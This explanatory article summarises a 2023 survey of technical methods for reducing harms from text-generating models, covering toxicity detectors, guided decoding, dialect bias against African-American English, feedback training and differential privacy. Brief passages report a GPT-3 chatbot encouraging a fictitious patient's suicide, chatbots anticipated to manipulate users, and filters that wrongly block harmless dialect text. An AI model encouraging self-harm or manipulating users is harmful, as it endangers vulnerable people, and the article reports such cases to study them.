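# "Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm: So What Can We Do About It?", the 2023 survey by Sachin Kumar and colleagues

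## What is the survey, and which harms does it cover?

*Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm* (2023) is a survey article by the natural language processing researchers Sachin Kumar, Vidhisha Balachandran, Lucille Njoo, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Yulia Tsvetkov. It covers technical methods for reducing the harm that text-generating AI systems can do. Several earlier papers had listed the harms and called for safer models, but few had gathered the remedies in one place. The survey gathers them for researchers and product developers, and groups them by the stage of a system's development or use at which they apply.

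The project began as a tutorial that Kumar, Balachandran and Tsvetkov taught online on April 26, 2022 at The WebConf (2022), a conference on web research. Their outline had three places to intervene (the data, the model and the finished output) and treated the detection of harmful text as a separate subject. The survey followed as a preprint in October 2022 and was published in May 2023 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, which met in Dubrovnik. The published version has a fourth level of intervention, which includes detection. It also has a passage on "the ChatGPT era", added because OpenAI had released ChatGPT after the preprint appeared. In December 2023 all five authors organised a three-hour tutorial on the survey at EMNLP, another large conference in the field. *Mitigating Societal Harms in Large Language Models* (2023) describes that tutorial. Kumar was a doctoral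 student at Carnegie Mellon University when the survey came out and is now an assistant professor at Ohio State University.

Many of the experiments behind the survey used older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and Kumar and colleagues expected that someone might have to update or even redo their work.

### From raw text to a product

A language model, in the survey's sense, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Anastasopoulos (2024), in *LLM Alignment and Harms Typology*, a summer-school lecture on the same material, illustrated this with the unfinished sentence "EMNLP 2023 will be held in". The model gives every possible next token a probability, including Singapore (the right answer), Brussels, Thailand and Mexico. It computes p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of token wₜ given all the tokens before it.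 Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

Getting from there to something a person can use takes five steps:

1. Developers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web.
2. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts this text well. The amount of text runs from around a hundred billion tokens into the trillions.
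3. In fine-tuning, they or other people train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or on feedback, so that it translates, summarises or follows instructions.
4. Decoding turns the probabilities into actual text. The simplest procedure takes the most probable token every time, while others draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.
5. An application, such as a chat assistant or the autocomplete in an email program, passes the user's words to the model and displays the result.

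Pretraining optimises a model to predict text, without measuring whether that text is true, polite or respectful of privacy. A model that predicts web text well will also predict its prejudices well, and some groups write more of that text than others. Anastasopoulos cites Reddit, a common source of training text, where 67% of users in the United States are men and 64% are between 18 and 29.

### The six harms

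Kumar and colleagues group six harms under three headings. Stereotyping and discrimination is text that reinforces stereotypes or perpetuates bias against disadvantaged groups, whether by gender, race, religion, sexuality or some combination. For instance, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The disadvantaged group can be an unexpected one. Anastasopoulos cites work by Njoo and others in which models associated mental health problems with women and overlooked them in men.

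Toxicity is language that is offensive, threatening, violent or otherwise harmful. It can be open, like hate speech, or veiled, like a microaggression (a small slight against a member of some group, often unintended). Models can produce it even when users don't ask for it. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which large models produced offensive language after prompts that seemed harmless.

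The same heading includes exclusion, where a model works worse for speakers of some languages or dialects. In a test that Anastasopoulos showed in the lecture, ChatGPT in January 2023 translated languages with little digital text much worse than widely used ones.

Misinformation and disinformation are both false content, but they differ in intent. A model produces misinformation inadvertently, as when GPT-3 wrote a fluent summary that contained incorrect information. Disinformation is false content meant to deceive. The standard example is Grover, a model that researchers built to study machine-written fake news. Raters found its propaganda more plausible than the human-written original.

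Finally, a privacy violation occurs when a model reproduces personal information from its training data. GPT-2, for example, output phone numbers and email addresses from the web without any malicious prompting.

### What the list takes from its source, and what it drops

Kumar and colleagues say they follow the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind. The taxonomy lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It separates risks that researchers had already observed in language models from those they only anticipated.

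The survey's version is narrower than it looks, even where the headings match. Take exclusion. Weidinger and colleagues separate poor performance for some groups from what they call exclusionary norms, meaning text that treats one way of living as the only one. An earlier and longer report, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, has the example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. Kumar and colleagues keep the word "exclusion" and define it as unequal performance only. Privacy shrinks in a similar way. Weidinger and colleagues also worried about a model that correctly infers someone's religion or sexual orientation from the way they write, which can happen even if the training data contain nothing about that person. The survey deals only with data that the model has memorised. (By 2024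 Anastasopoulos had widened this part, and the lecture included personal details that users themselves type into a chatbot.)

Weidinger and colleagues classify disinformation as a malicious use, along with fraud, malicious code and mass surveillance. Kumar and colleagues instead group it with misinformation, since both involve false text. They explicitly exclude the other malicious uses, as well as economic and environmental effects, because these problems need regulation and policy in addition to technical work. That is a good reason to leave out job losses or carbon emissions. It seems weaker for fraud, since a request for a scam email passes through the same model and filters as a request for an insult.

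The survey does not mention one of the six areas, harms that arise from conversation itself. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to treat human-like chatbots as more capable or more caring than they are, to rely on them where this is unsafe, and to tell them things they would otherwise keep private. They also expected such systems to manipulate people, and noted that this can work even on users who know they are talking to a machine. Most of these risks were still classed as "anticipated" in 2022, so the omission was defensible, and Kumar and colleagues concede in general terms that they will have missed some harms.

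This is still odd, because the survey's introduction cites a chatbot that "even encouraged suicide". In that incident, medical practitioners testing a chatbot built on GPT-3 asked it whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". Weidinger and colleagues count this as misinformation, in effect bad medical advice. That label fits a test with no real patient, but it fits much less well when a real person has been talking to the chatbot for months.

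In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, alleging that it was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide, and other families also sued, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). On Character.AI, people converse with chatbots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. The company barred under-18s from back-and-forth conversation, agreed to settle five of the cases in early 2026, and filed for bankruptcy that October. In December it announced a buyer for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

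The survey describes nothing comparable to barring minors from chatbot conversations. Every method it covers at the application level starts by scoring a piece of text, and a toxicity classifier may never flag anything written by a chatbot that a lonely teenager trusts too much.

### Four levels, and who can act at each

The authors use "intervention" to mean any technical step meant to prevent or reduce a harm. They group interventions into four levels that follow the steps from raw text to product, and they discuss the levels in reverse, starting with the one closest to the user.

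At the application level, whoever runs the product checks the model's text before users see it, and can hide it or add a warning. This requires a detector, a classifier that scores text for a harm such as toxicity or factual error, but no access to the model's internals. Output-level methods change decoding or rewrite finished text. They suit developers who use someone else's model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model and receiving its output. The methods available to them depend on the provider, because some APIs expose the model's probabilities or even its parameters, while others return only text.

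Interventions at the model level change the parameters through training, fine-tuning or direct editing. Most researchers can't train a large model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes far fewer resources. In practice, only the large institutions that assemble the training text and pretrain the models can intervene at the data level. According to Anastasopoulos, the interventions open to someone depend on their resources and how much of the model's internals they can see.

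The borders between levels are partly conventional. For example, the survey puts fine-tuning on cleaned-up data at the model level, while Kumar and colleagues' EMNLP tutorial abstract puts it at the data level.

The survey's main table lists dozens of papers by level, method and harm. Reduced to methods alone, it looks like this:

| Level | Discrimination | Toxicity | Exclusion | Misinformation, factual error | Disinformation | Privacy |
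|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | – | detection | – | detection | detection | – |
| Output | – | reranking, controlled decoding, rewriting | – | reranking, controlled decoding, editing | – | controlled decoding |
| Model | fine-tuning | training, fine-tuning, model editing | fine-tuning | architecture, training, model editing | – | training |
| Data | augmentation | filtering, augmentation | – | – | – | filtering |

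Toxicity is the only harm with an entry at every level, and ten of the table's 24 cells are empty. Some of these gaps are less informative than others because they come from labelling. For example, the discrimination column has no entry at the output level, but the survey discusses a method for correcting bias in finished text and files it under toxicity. Privacy has no entry at the application level, but the survey mentions filters that block word-for-word copies of training data and reports that they are insufficient for code.

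The survey lists no data-level methods for reducing factual error. Kumar and colleagues explain that unsupported claims are hard to define and hard to find in a huge corpus, and they call factuality a by-product of training. Weidinger and colleagues go further, arguing that even training only on true statements would not guarantee accurate output. A model learns which strings of words are likely, and "birds can fly" is almost the same string as "birds cannot fly". This is a convincing argument against a guarantee, but it does not show that cleaner data would leave the error rate unchanged. The gap in the survey may partly reflect what people had tried by 2022.

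In the survey's grid, disinformation appears only under detection, where the entry is for classifiers that guess whether a machine wrote a text. The reader must still decide whether to believe it. A false news story can be word for word the same whether the user wants it for a novel or for a propaganda campaign. Weidinger and colleagues observed that telling these uses apart requires knowing the user's purpose, which developers may not be able to learn, at least not without invading privacy. The main defence they named was to limit and monitor who uses a model, but the grid has no row for decisions about access.

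Exclusion has a single entry, fine-tuning, for work that adapts models to languages and dialects with little text. The data cell is empty, although better representation of neglected languages in the training text is the first remedy that Weidinger and colleagues list. More troubling, exclusion appears in the rest of the survey mostly as a side effect of fighting toxicity. Toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African-American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Decoding methods that steer away from toxic text also steer away from AAE, and filters that clean the training data remove documents written in it.

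## What can be done about the text a model produces?

Almost all the methods at the survey's application and output levels depend on a detector, and they inherit its mistakes.

### Detectors, redaction and flagging

To build the oldest detectors, developers compiled lists of slurs, or counted short word sequences, capital letters and punctuation marks, and then fitted a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature it finds. Such a detector's decisions are easy to explain, but it relies too heavily on particular words. It flags harmless text that contains them, and malicious users can evade it by avoiding them.

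Neural classifiers take context into account, and fine-tuning a pretrained language model works better than training a classifier from scratch. The survey's examples include Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw plans to end the service after December 31, 2026, citing falling demand for a standalone tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as the loss of a measurement tool for research. Several of the experiments below used Perspective to decide which texts were toxic, so anyone repeating them will need another scorer.

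Neural detectors still depend too much on individual words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 test of two research models and two commercial moderation services. All four classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracies between roughly 18% and 40%. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data had plenty of it.

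Factual errors are harder to detect than toxicity. Developers typically use rules to insert errors into correct text, then train a classifier to spot them. These classifiers generalise poorly to the errors models make, and their scores agree only weakly with human judgements.

When a detector identifies harmful text, an application can redact it or flag it with a warning. Kumar and colleagues think flagging helps even when the detector is imperfect, since it reminds users to be sceptical. Presumably that holds only if the warnings are right often enough for people to keep reading them.

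The survey gives two cases where warning labels can fail. A voice assistant has no screen for a label, so its designers have to find another way to convey doubt. In autocomplete, such as Gmail's Smart Compose, a warning may not stop a user from accepting the suggested words, and the survey says redaction isn't an option. That claim seems too strong, since an email program can withhold the suggestion.

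### Rewriting and reranking

A developer can try to repair a bad text instead of hiding it. The simplest editors keep, delete or replace each token. This works for a loaded adjective, but not when the whole sentence needs to change. For tasks like translation and summarisation, developers can train an editor on triplets of source, flawed output and correct version. Open-ended writing has no single correct version, so researchers often damage clean text and train a model to restore it. As with factual-error detectors, the artificial damage may not resemble a model's real mistakes.

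Reranking selects among outputs instead of editing them. The developer samples several outputs, scores each with a detector, and either keeps the best or rejects every one that fails. This requires no access to the model's internals and can work well for one common harm.

Sampling until an output passes every detector takes many more attempts when there are several requirements. Suppose an output has a one-in-five chance of passing each of three independent detectors. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 0.8% of outputs pass all three. The chance that ten samples all fail is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%, and it takes 87 samples to have an even chance of at least one acceptable output. Real detectors aren't independent, and a calm, careful text may well pass all of them. But requirements can also conflict, which makes the odds worse.

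### Guided decoding

Guided decoding applies the detector while the model is writing. At every step it adjusts the probability of each possible next token x:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · d(x)^w

Here p(x) is the model's probability for x, d(x) is the detector's probability that the text stays harmless if x comes next, and w sets the strength of the control. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With w = 0, the model's probabilities are unchanged.

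Say the model is choosing between "kind", "rude" and a harmless word from a dialect that the detector wrongly associates with toxicity:

| Next word | p(x) | d(x) | p′(x) at w = 1 | p′(x) at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| "rude" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| harmless dialect word | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At w = 1 the products are 0.27, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives the probabilities in the table. The method correctly suppresses "rude", but it suppresses the harmless word just as strongly. If the detector had scored that word 0.9 as well, its probability would have risen to 0.36. Increasing w makes the mistake worse.

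The crudest variant sets the probability of listed offensive words to zero. GeDi scores possible next words with a second, smaller language model, while PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the main model's internal state at each step. All three methods work on unfinished text, which makes harm difficult to detect when it depends on how the sentence ends.

### What detoxification did to African-American English

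The survey's main evidence that fixing one harm can cause another comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021). They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, filtering (generate ten outputs and return the least toxic) and DAPT, which fine-tunes the model on nontoxic text and so belongs to the survey's model level. All four used the same collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or nontoxic.

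The automatic test used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 62 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 62 tokens. Xu and colleagues measured it on nontoxic tweets in White-aligned English (varieties associated with white Americans), on versions of the same tweets in AAE, and on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Filtering doesn't change the model's predictions, so it has no separate score. The last column divides the AAE figure by the White-aligned one:

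| Model | White-aligned English | AAE | Identity mentions | AAE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 62 | 193 | 129 | 3.1 |
| DAPT | 156 | 540 | 425 | 3.5 |
| PPLM | 133 | 425 | 555 | 3.2 |
| GeDi, at low strength | 95 | 328 | 384 | 3.5 |

Every detoxification method made the model worse on all three kinds of harmless text. Part of this comes from the setup, because the methods were trained on comments and tested on tweets. For AAE, most of the gap existed before detoxification, and the ratio rose only slightly at these settings. The damage is much clearer for tweets that mention minorities, where PPLM more than quadrupled perplexity, compared with roughly doubling it on White-aligned tweets.

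The large AAE result comes from turning up GeDi's strength, w. As Xu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5, the ratio went from 3.1 to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally about 384. These settings are all well below GeDi's default of 30, at which perplexity became nearly infinite. The growth is so steep because w is an exponent in the formula above, which lowers the probability of a word scored 0.1, relative to a word scored 0.9, by a factor of 9 at w = 1 and about 59,000 at w = 5. But perplexity rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to even a few words, so a ratio of 384 doesn't mean that the model's writing is hundreds of times worse.

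The crowdworker test is closer to what a user would notice. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models continue each for 30 tokens. Three workers compared each continuation with one from untreated GPT-2. The detoxified models were less toxic, though filtering did poorly because GPT-2 rarely wrote a nontoxic continuation of a toxic prompt, even in ten attempts. Quality generally fell too, and topicality, fluency and style fell further on AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often on AAE prompts as on White-aligned ones. The sample is small, and Xu and colleagues blame crowdworkers' unfamiliarity with AAE for part of the bias in toxicity data, so crowdworkers are also questionable judges of fluency in AAE.

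Xu and colleagues argue that users who speak AAE may have to switch dialect to get good service. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Biased labels

Their explanation is that the detectors learned from biased labels. Annotators who don't know AAE misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for those minorities appear disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. Xu and colleagues didn't test this by correcting the labels and repeating the experiment, but there is strong evidence for the labelling problem, mainly from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019).

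In one example from that paper, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way to say the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%. Sap and colleagues also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier for one collection marked 46% of the AAE tweets as offensive, against 9% of the White-aligned ones, so it added its own errors to any bias in the labels. When they ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets, AAE tweets were more than twice as likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. This counts as bias only if tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, which Sap and colleagues explicitly assume.

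In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a popular open toxicity model scored AAE text, on average, 1.8 times as toxic as standard English.

Sap and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which was to change the instructions given to annotators. When they asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, the workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. That share fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of such remedies, warns that this kind of prompting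 can also add to annotators' biases. It also matters who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Perspective's scores for anti-Black text matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs more closely than they matched other people's ratings.

Xu and colleagues propose better labelling along these lines, and training methods that produce accurate detectors despite biased data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) had already described one attempt at such a method, which trains classifiers to disregard signs of AAE. But careful labelling costs more, and Xu and colleagues judged the best debiasing methods "still far from perfect".

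Without a better detector, adjusting the threshold only reduces one harm by increasing another. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a detector less sensitive so that it flags less African American English (AAE) also gives AAE speakers less protection from real abuse.

### Adjusting the whole sentence

Kumar had worked on an alternative to token-by-token control before the survey came out. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, call it MuCoLa. It revises a complete sentence repeatedly, so the detector always has a whole text to judge. The developer sets a limit εᵢ for each harm measure fᵢ, for example a toxicity probability below 0.01, and MuCoLa looks for a sentence y with low "energy":

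E(y) = −log P(y) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ)

The first term is small when the language model assigns the sentence a high probability. Each λᵢ is a penalty weight that grows while the sentence breaks the corresponding limit and shrinks towards zero once the sentence is within that limit.

MuCoLa starts with a random token in every position and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. It calculates the gradient, the direction of change in these vectors that raises the energy fastest, and takes a step in the opposite direction. It adds random noise so that repeated runs give different sentences, then moves each vector to the nearest real token. It repeats these steps up to 250 times.

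The advantage over guided decoding is that the detector eventually stops affecting the sentence. Once the sentence meets every limit and the penalties have faded, only −log P(y) remains, and the result is close to something the model might have written without the detector. In guided decoding, the detector affects every word, even in sentences that would not have been toxic.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 short continuations of each. Untreated GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 11.8% for DExperts, the best of the other methods tested, and 8.8% for MuCoLa, whose text was also closer in perplexity to GPT-2's own.

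MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding, and the developer has to fix the length of the text in advance. Longer outputs tended to end in repetition. MuCoLa also struggles with conflicting demands, and failed about 90% of the time when the task was a positive continuation containing a typically negative word, or the reverse. It needs the model's gradients, so developers can't use it through an API that returns only text. According to the survey, such techniques needed more work before practical use.

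MuCoLa doesn't solve the dialect problem either. If a detector scores a harmless AAE sentence as 95% toxic, a limit of 1% rules that sentence out.

### Control during generation since the survey

Researchers have kept developing both approaches. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) adapts MuCoLa to make models write safer programs. Guided decoding now mostly uses a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several such methods, some designed mainly to reduce the computation the reward model requires. Earlier criticisms still apply. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), safety methods that act during decoding often add computation, make answers less useful and transfer poorly between models. The dialect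 problem also affects reward models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which they were about 4% less accurate on AAE and often scored standard English higher.

Much recent work instead uses activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) but not its parameters. A typical method takes the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text, such as polite and rude, and adds it to the model's activations while it writes.

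Some of these techniques have since proved unreliable. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which Kumar co-wrote, tested three well-known steering methods on up to 36 models. One of them, DoLa, is meant to reduce factual errors. It compares the model's predictions at its final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. The original study had tried it only on the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain there, from 26% to 32% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. On Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, accuracy on the same measure didn't change, and on the largest Qwen 2 model it fell from 44% to 39%. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to jump at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to distinguish them.

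The other two methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector meant to make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. The benchmark was 90% of the accuracy the model gets with five examples in the prompt. The better method reached it in only 52% of the combinations of model and task when its settings were tuned for each case, and in 20% with default settings. None of these experiments measured toxicity, so they don't show that the decoding methods in the survey fail. But they are a good reason not to trust results from a single model family, and much of the survey's evidence on detoxification comes from GPT-2.

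A simpler alternative is to ask the model for what you want. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method produced the desired behaviour more strongly than a prompt without also causing more side effects. But in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a newer steering method compares well with prompting on some tests, though prompting does better with complex instructions.

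One of the better results for steering concerns AAE itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six open models, all much larger than GPT-2. Their perplexity on AAE was 2.4 to 5.1 times that on standard English. Xu and colleagues found a ratio of about 3 in untreated GPT-2, so the gap has not closed, although the texts and test differ. Steering the models towards AAE worked better than prompting or light fine-tuning. Three native speakers on the research team, who didn't know which text was which, judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases, against 10% for the original. Even so, steering cut perplexity on AAE by at most 13%, and when the steered models had to choose how to continue a text in AAE, they still picked the standard English version between a third and half of the time.

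## What can be done to the model and its training data?

Kumar and colleagues object to training safer models from scratch mainly because it is expensive. But they also observe that research on such training lagged behind research on larger models even at organisations that could afford both.

### Labels, instructions and feedback

Control codes are labels in the training text. Developers mark each document as toxic or nontoxic, train the model to predict text given its label, and later put the nontoxic label in front of every prompt. At this scale a detector has to label the documents, so its bias against AAE presumably carries over. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a later version on a model with a billion parameters, in which each training document opened with a sentence stating whether it was toxic. On a test built around minority groups,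 the model's average toxicity score fell from 41 to 19 out of 100. On prompts designed to draw toxic text out of GPT-2, the score fell only from 31 to 30.

Instruction training teaches a model using tasks described in ordinary language, such as "summarise this article", paired with good responses. A model trained this way can also follow an instruction not to write anything harmful. Kumar and colleagues saw "some promise" in this approach and left it to future work.

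Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps:

1. People compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

In the third step they typically maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, p is the model in training, and p₀ is the same model before this step began. The second term penalises the model for drifting from p₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

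Kumar and colleagues prefer this to ordinary fine-tuning, which needs a small, carefully balanced dataset that the model may overfit to, becoming less useful for everything else. They are inconsistent about whether fine-tuning reduces factual errors. They report that reinforcement learning has led models to write more factual text, then say that fine-tuning "has not been shown to be useful in reducing information-related harms". They probably meant only ordinary fine-tuning in the second passage, since they recommend reinforcement learning as a direction for future work in the next sentence. But their classification puts reinforcement learning under fine-tuning, and their main table lists no fine-tuning method for factual errors.

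Instruction and feedback training are now standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls safety fine-tuning a core component of modern language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one recent method. Beam's developers trained one copy of their pretrained model for general ability. They trained a second copy on safety data, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The final model learned from both copies.

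This kind of training can be fragile. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a few hundred or fewer steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded.

### Retrieval and editing

To reduce factual errors, some researchers tried scoring each token partly on whether it agreed with a database of facts, but people have to compile such databases by hand, which is slow and expensive. Retrieval uses ordinary documents instead. The system finds a relevant text, for example on Wikipedia, and the model writes its answer using that text as input. Developers can update the model's knowledge by updating the documents. Kumar and colleagues note that the model may still ignore the document and make something up, and that retrieval slows both training and answering.

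Retrieval has also become common, often as web search. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, often include it.

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model. Some methods revise a single fact, such as who holds an office, by training a second network to predict a parameter change that alters only that fact. Others locate the parameters that store the fact and change them. To reduce toxicity, researchers have identified and removed neurons that contribute to harmful text. Kumar and colleagues consider editing more practical than fine-tuning because it takes less computation, and their only reservation is that fewer people had explored it.

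Model editing hasn't become a standard safety method as feedback training has. Research on unlearning, a related family of methods that try to remove whole areas of knowledge from a trained model, suggests one reason. Rathi and Radford (2026) review this work in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Unlearned knowledge comes back after a few steps of fine-tuning. That matters less for correcting an outdated fact, because nobody is trying to restore the old one.

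### Differential privacy

The survey's main remedy for models that memorise personal data is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

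Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, the trained model reveals little about whether a given record was in the data. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In practice, developers cap each record's influence at every training step and add random noise.

According to Kumar and colleagues, differential privacy requires retraining the model for each piece of private information to be removed. This seems to be a mistake, because its guarantee covers every record after a single training run. Their statement better fits the case where a person asks a company to delete their data from a finished model. To remove the data exactly, the company would have to retrain the model without it, whether or not the first run was private.

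Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model of that name, pretrained in a single differentially private run. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including any one sequence therefore makes no outcome more than about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from the small additive term δ. To test for memorised text, the developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no copies or near-copies, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some.

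The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. The developers' sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard bound multiplies ε by seven, from 2 to 14. The copies could then change the probability of an output by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the bound guarantees practically nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for a phone number that appears on many web pages, so removing duplicates still matters.

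Kumar and colleagues were right that protecting privacy is expensive, but much of the drawback is lower model quality. VaultGemma, which was trained with privacy protections, answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a Gemma model of the same size trained without them and 6% for the largest GPT-2. Its developers say it performs as well as models trained without such protections did roughly five years earlier.

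Differentially private training may also make factual errors more common. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so with ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about these topics. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human raters found more unsupported claims in that model's articles. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models write false claims in place of what they failed to learn, rather than leaving it out.

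### Filtering and augmentation

Filtering removes harmful documents before training. In 2023 most developers used lists of forbidden words or simple linear classifiers, because neural classifiers could be too slow for huge datasets. To protect privacy, they also removed personal information and duplicates. These basic steps are still in use. Beam's developers, for instance, removed near-duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data.

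Augmentation adds text to offset the harmful material in the training data. Researchers have tried adding counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful comments) and artificial examples that balance men and women in dialogue and translation data. Kumar and colleagues consider augmentation extremely difficult at scale.

Kumar and colleagues mainly worry that filtering removes harmless text by and about minorities. Their evidence comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. C4's creators had dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete clean. Using a classifier that guesses a text's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned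 English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed documents belonged to groups of documents that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with word lists at all.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *Data Caricatures*. By their figures, the list cut documents labelled AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, and the whole collection by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million.

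However, they used the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation, and the classifier is poor at this task. Three native speakers of AAE checked samples of the C4 documents it had labelled AAE. They confirmed 45% of the labels where the classifier was least confident, and only 23% where it was most confident. It was trained on tweets, and other kinds of text can mislead it, for example by including artists' names such as "Lil Wayne". The true number of AAE documents lost is therefore probably much smaller than the number counted. The true percentage could be higher or lower than 37%, depending on whether mislabelled pages are more likely than real AAE pages to contain a forbidden word.

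Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer filters, which score text for language, toxicity or quality, on another web collection. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAE than to White-aligned English. Keeping more of the text labelled AAE wouldn't be enough to fix this. The native speakers found features of AAE in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of those were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.

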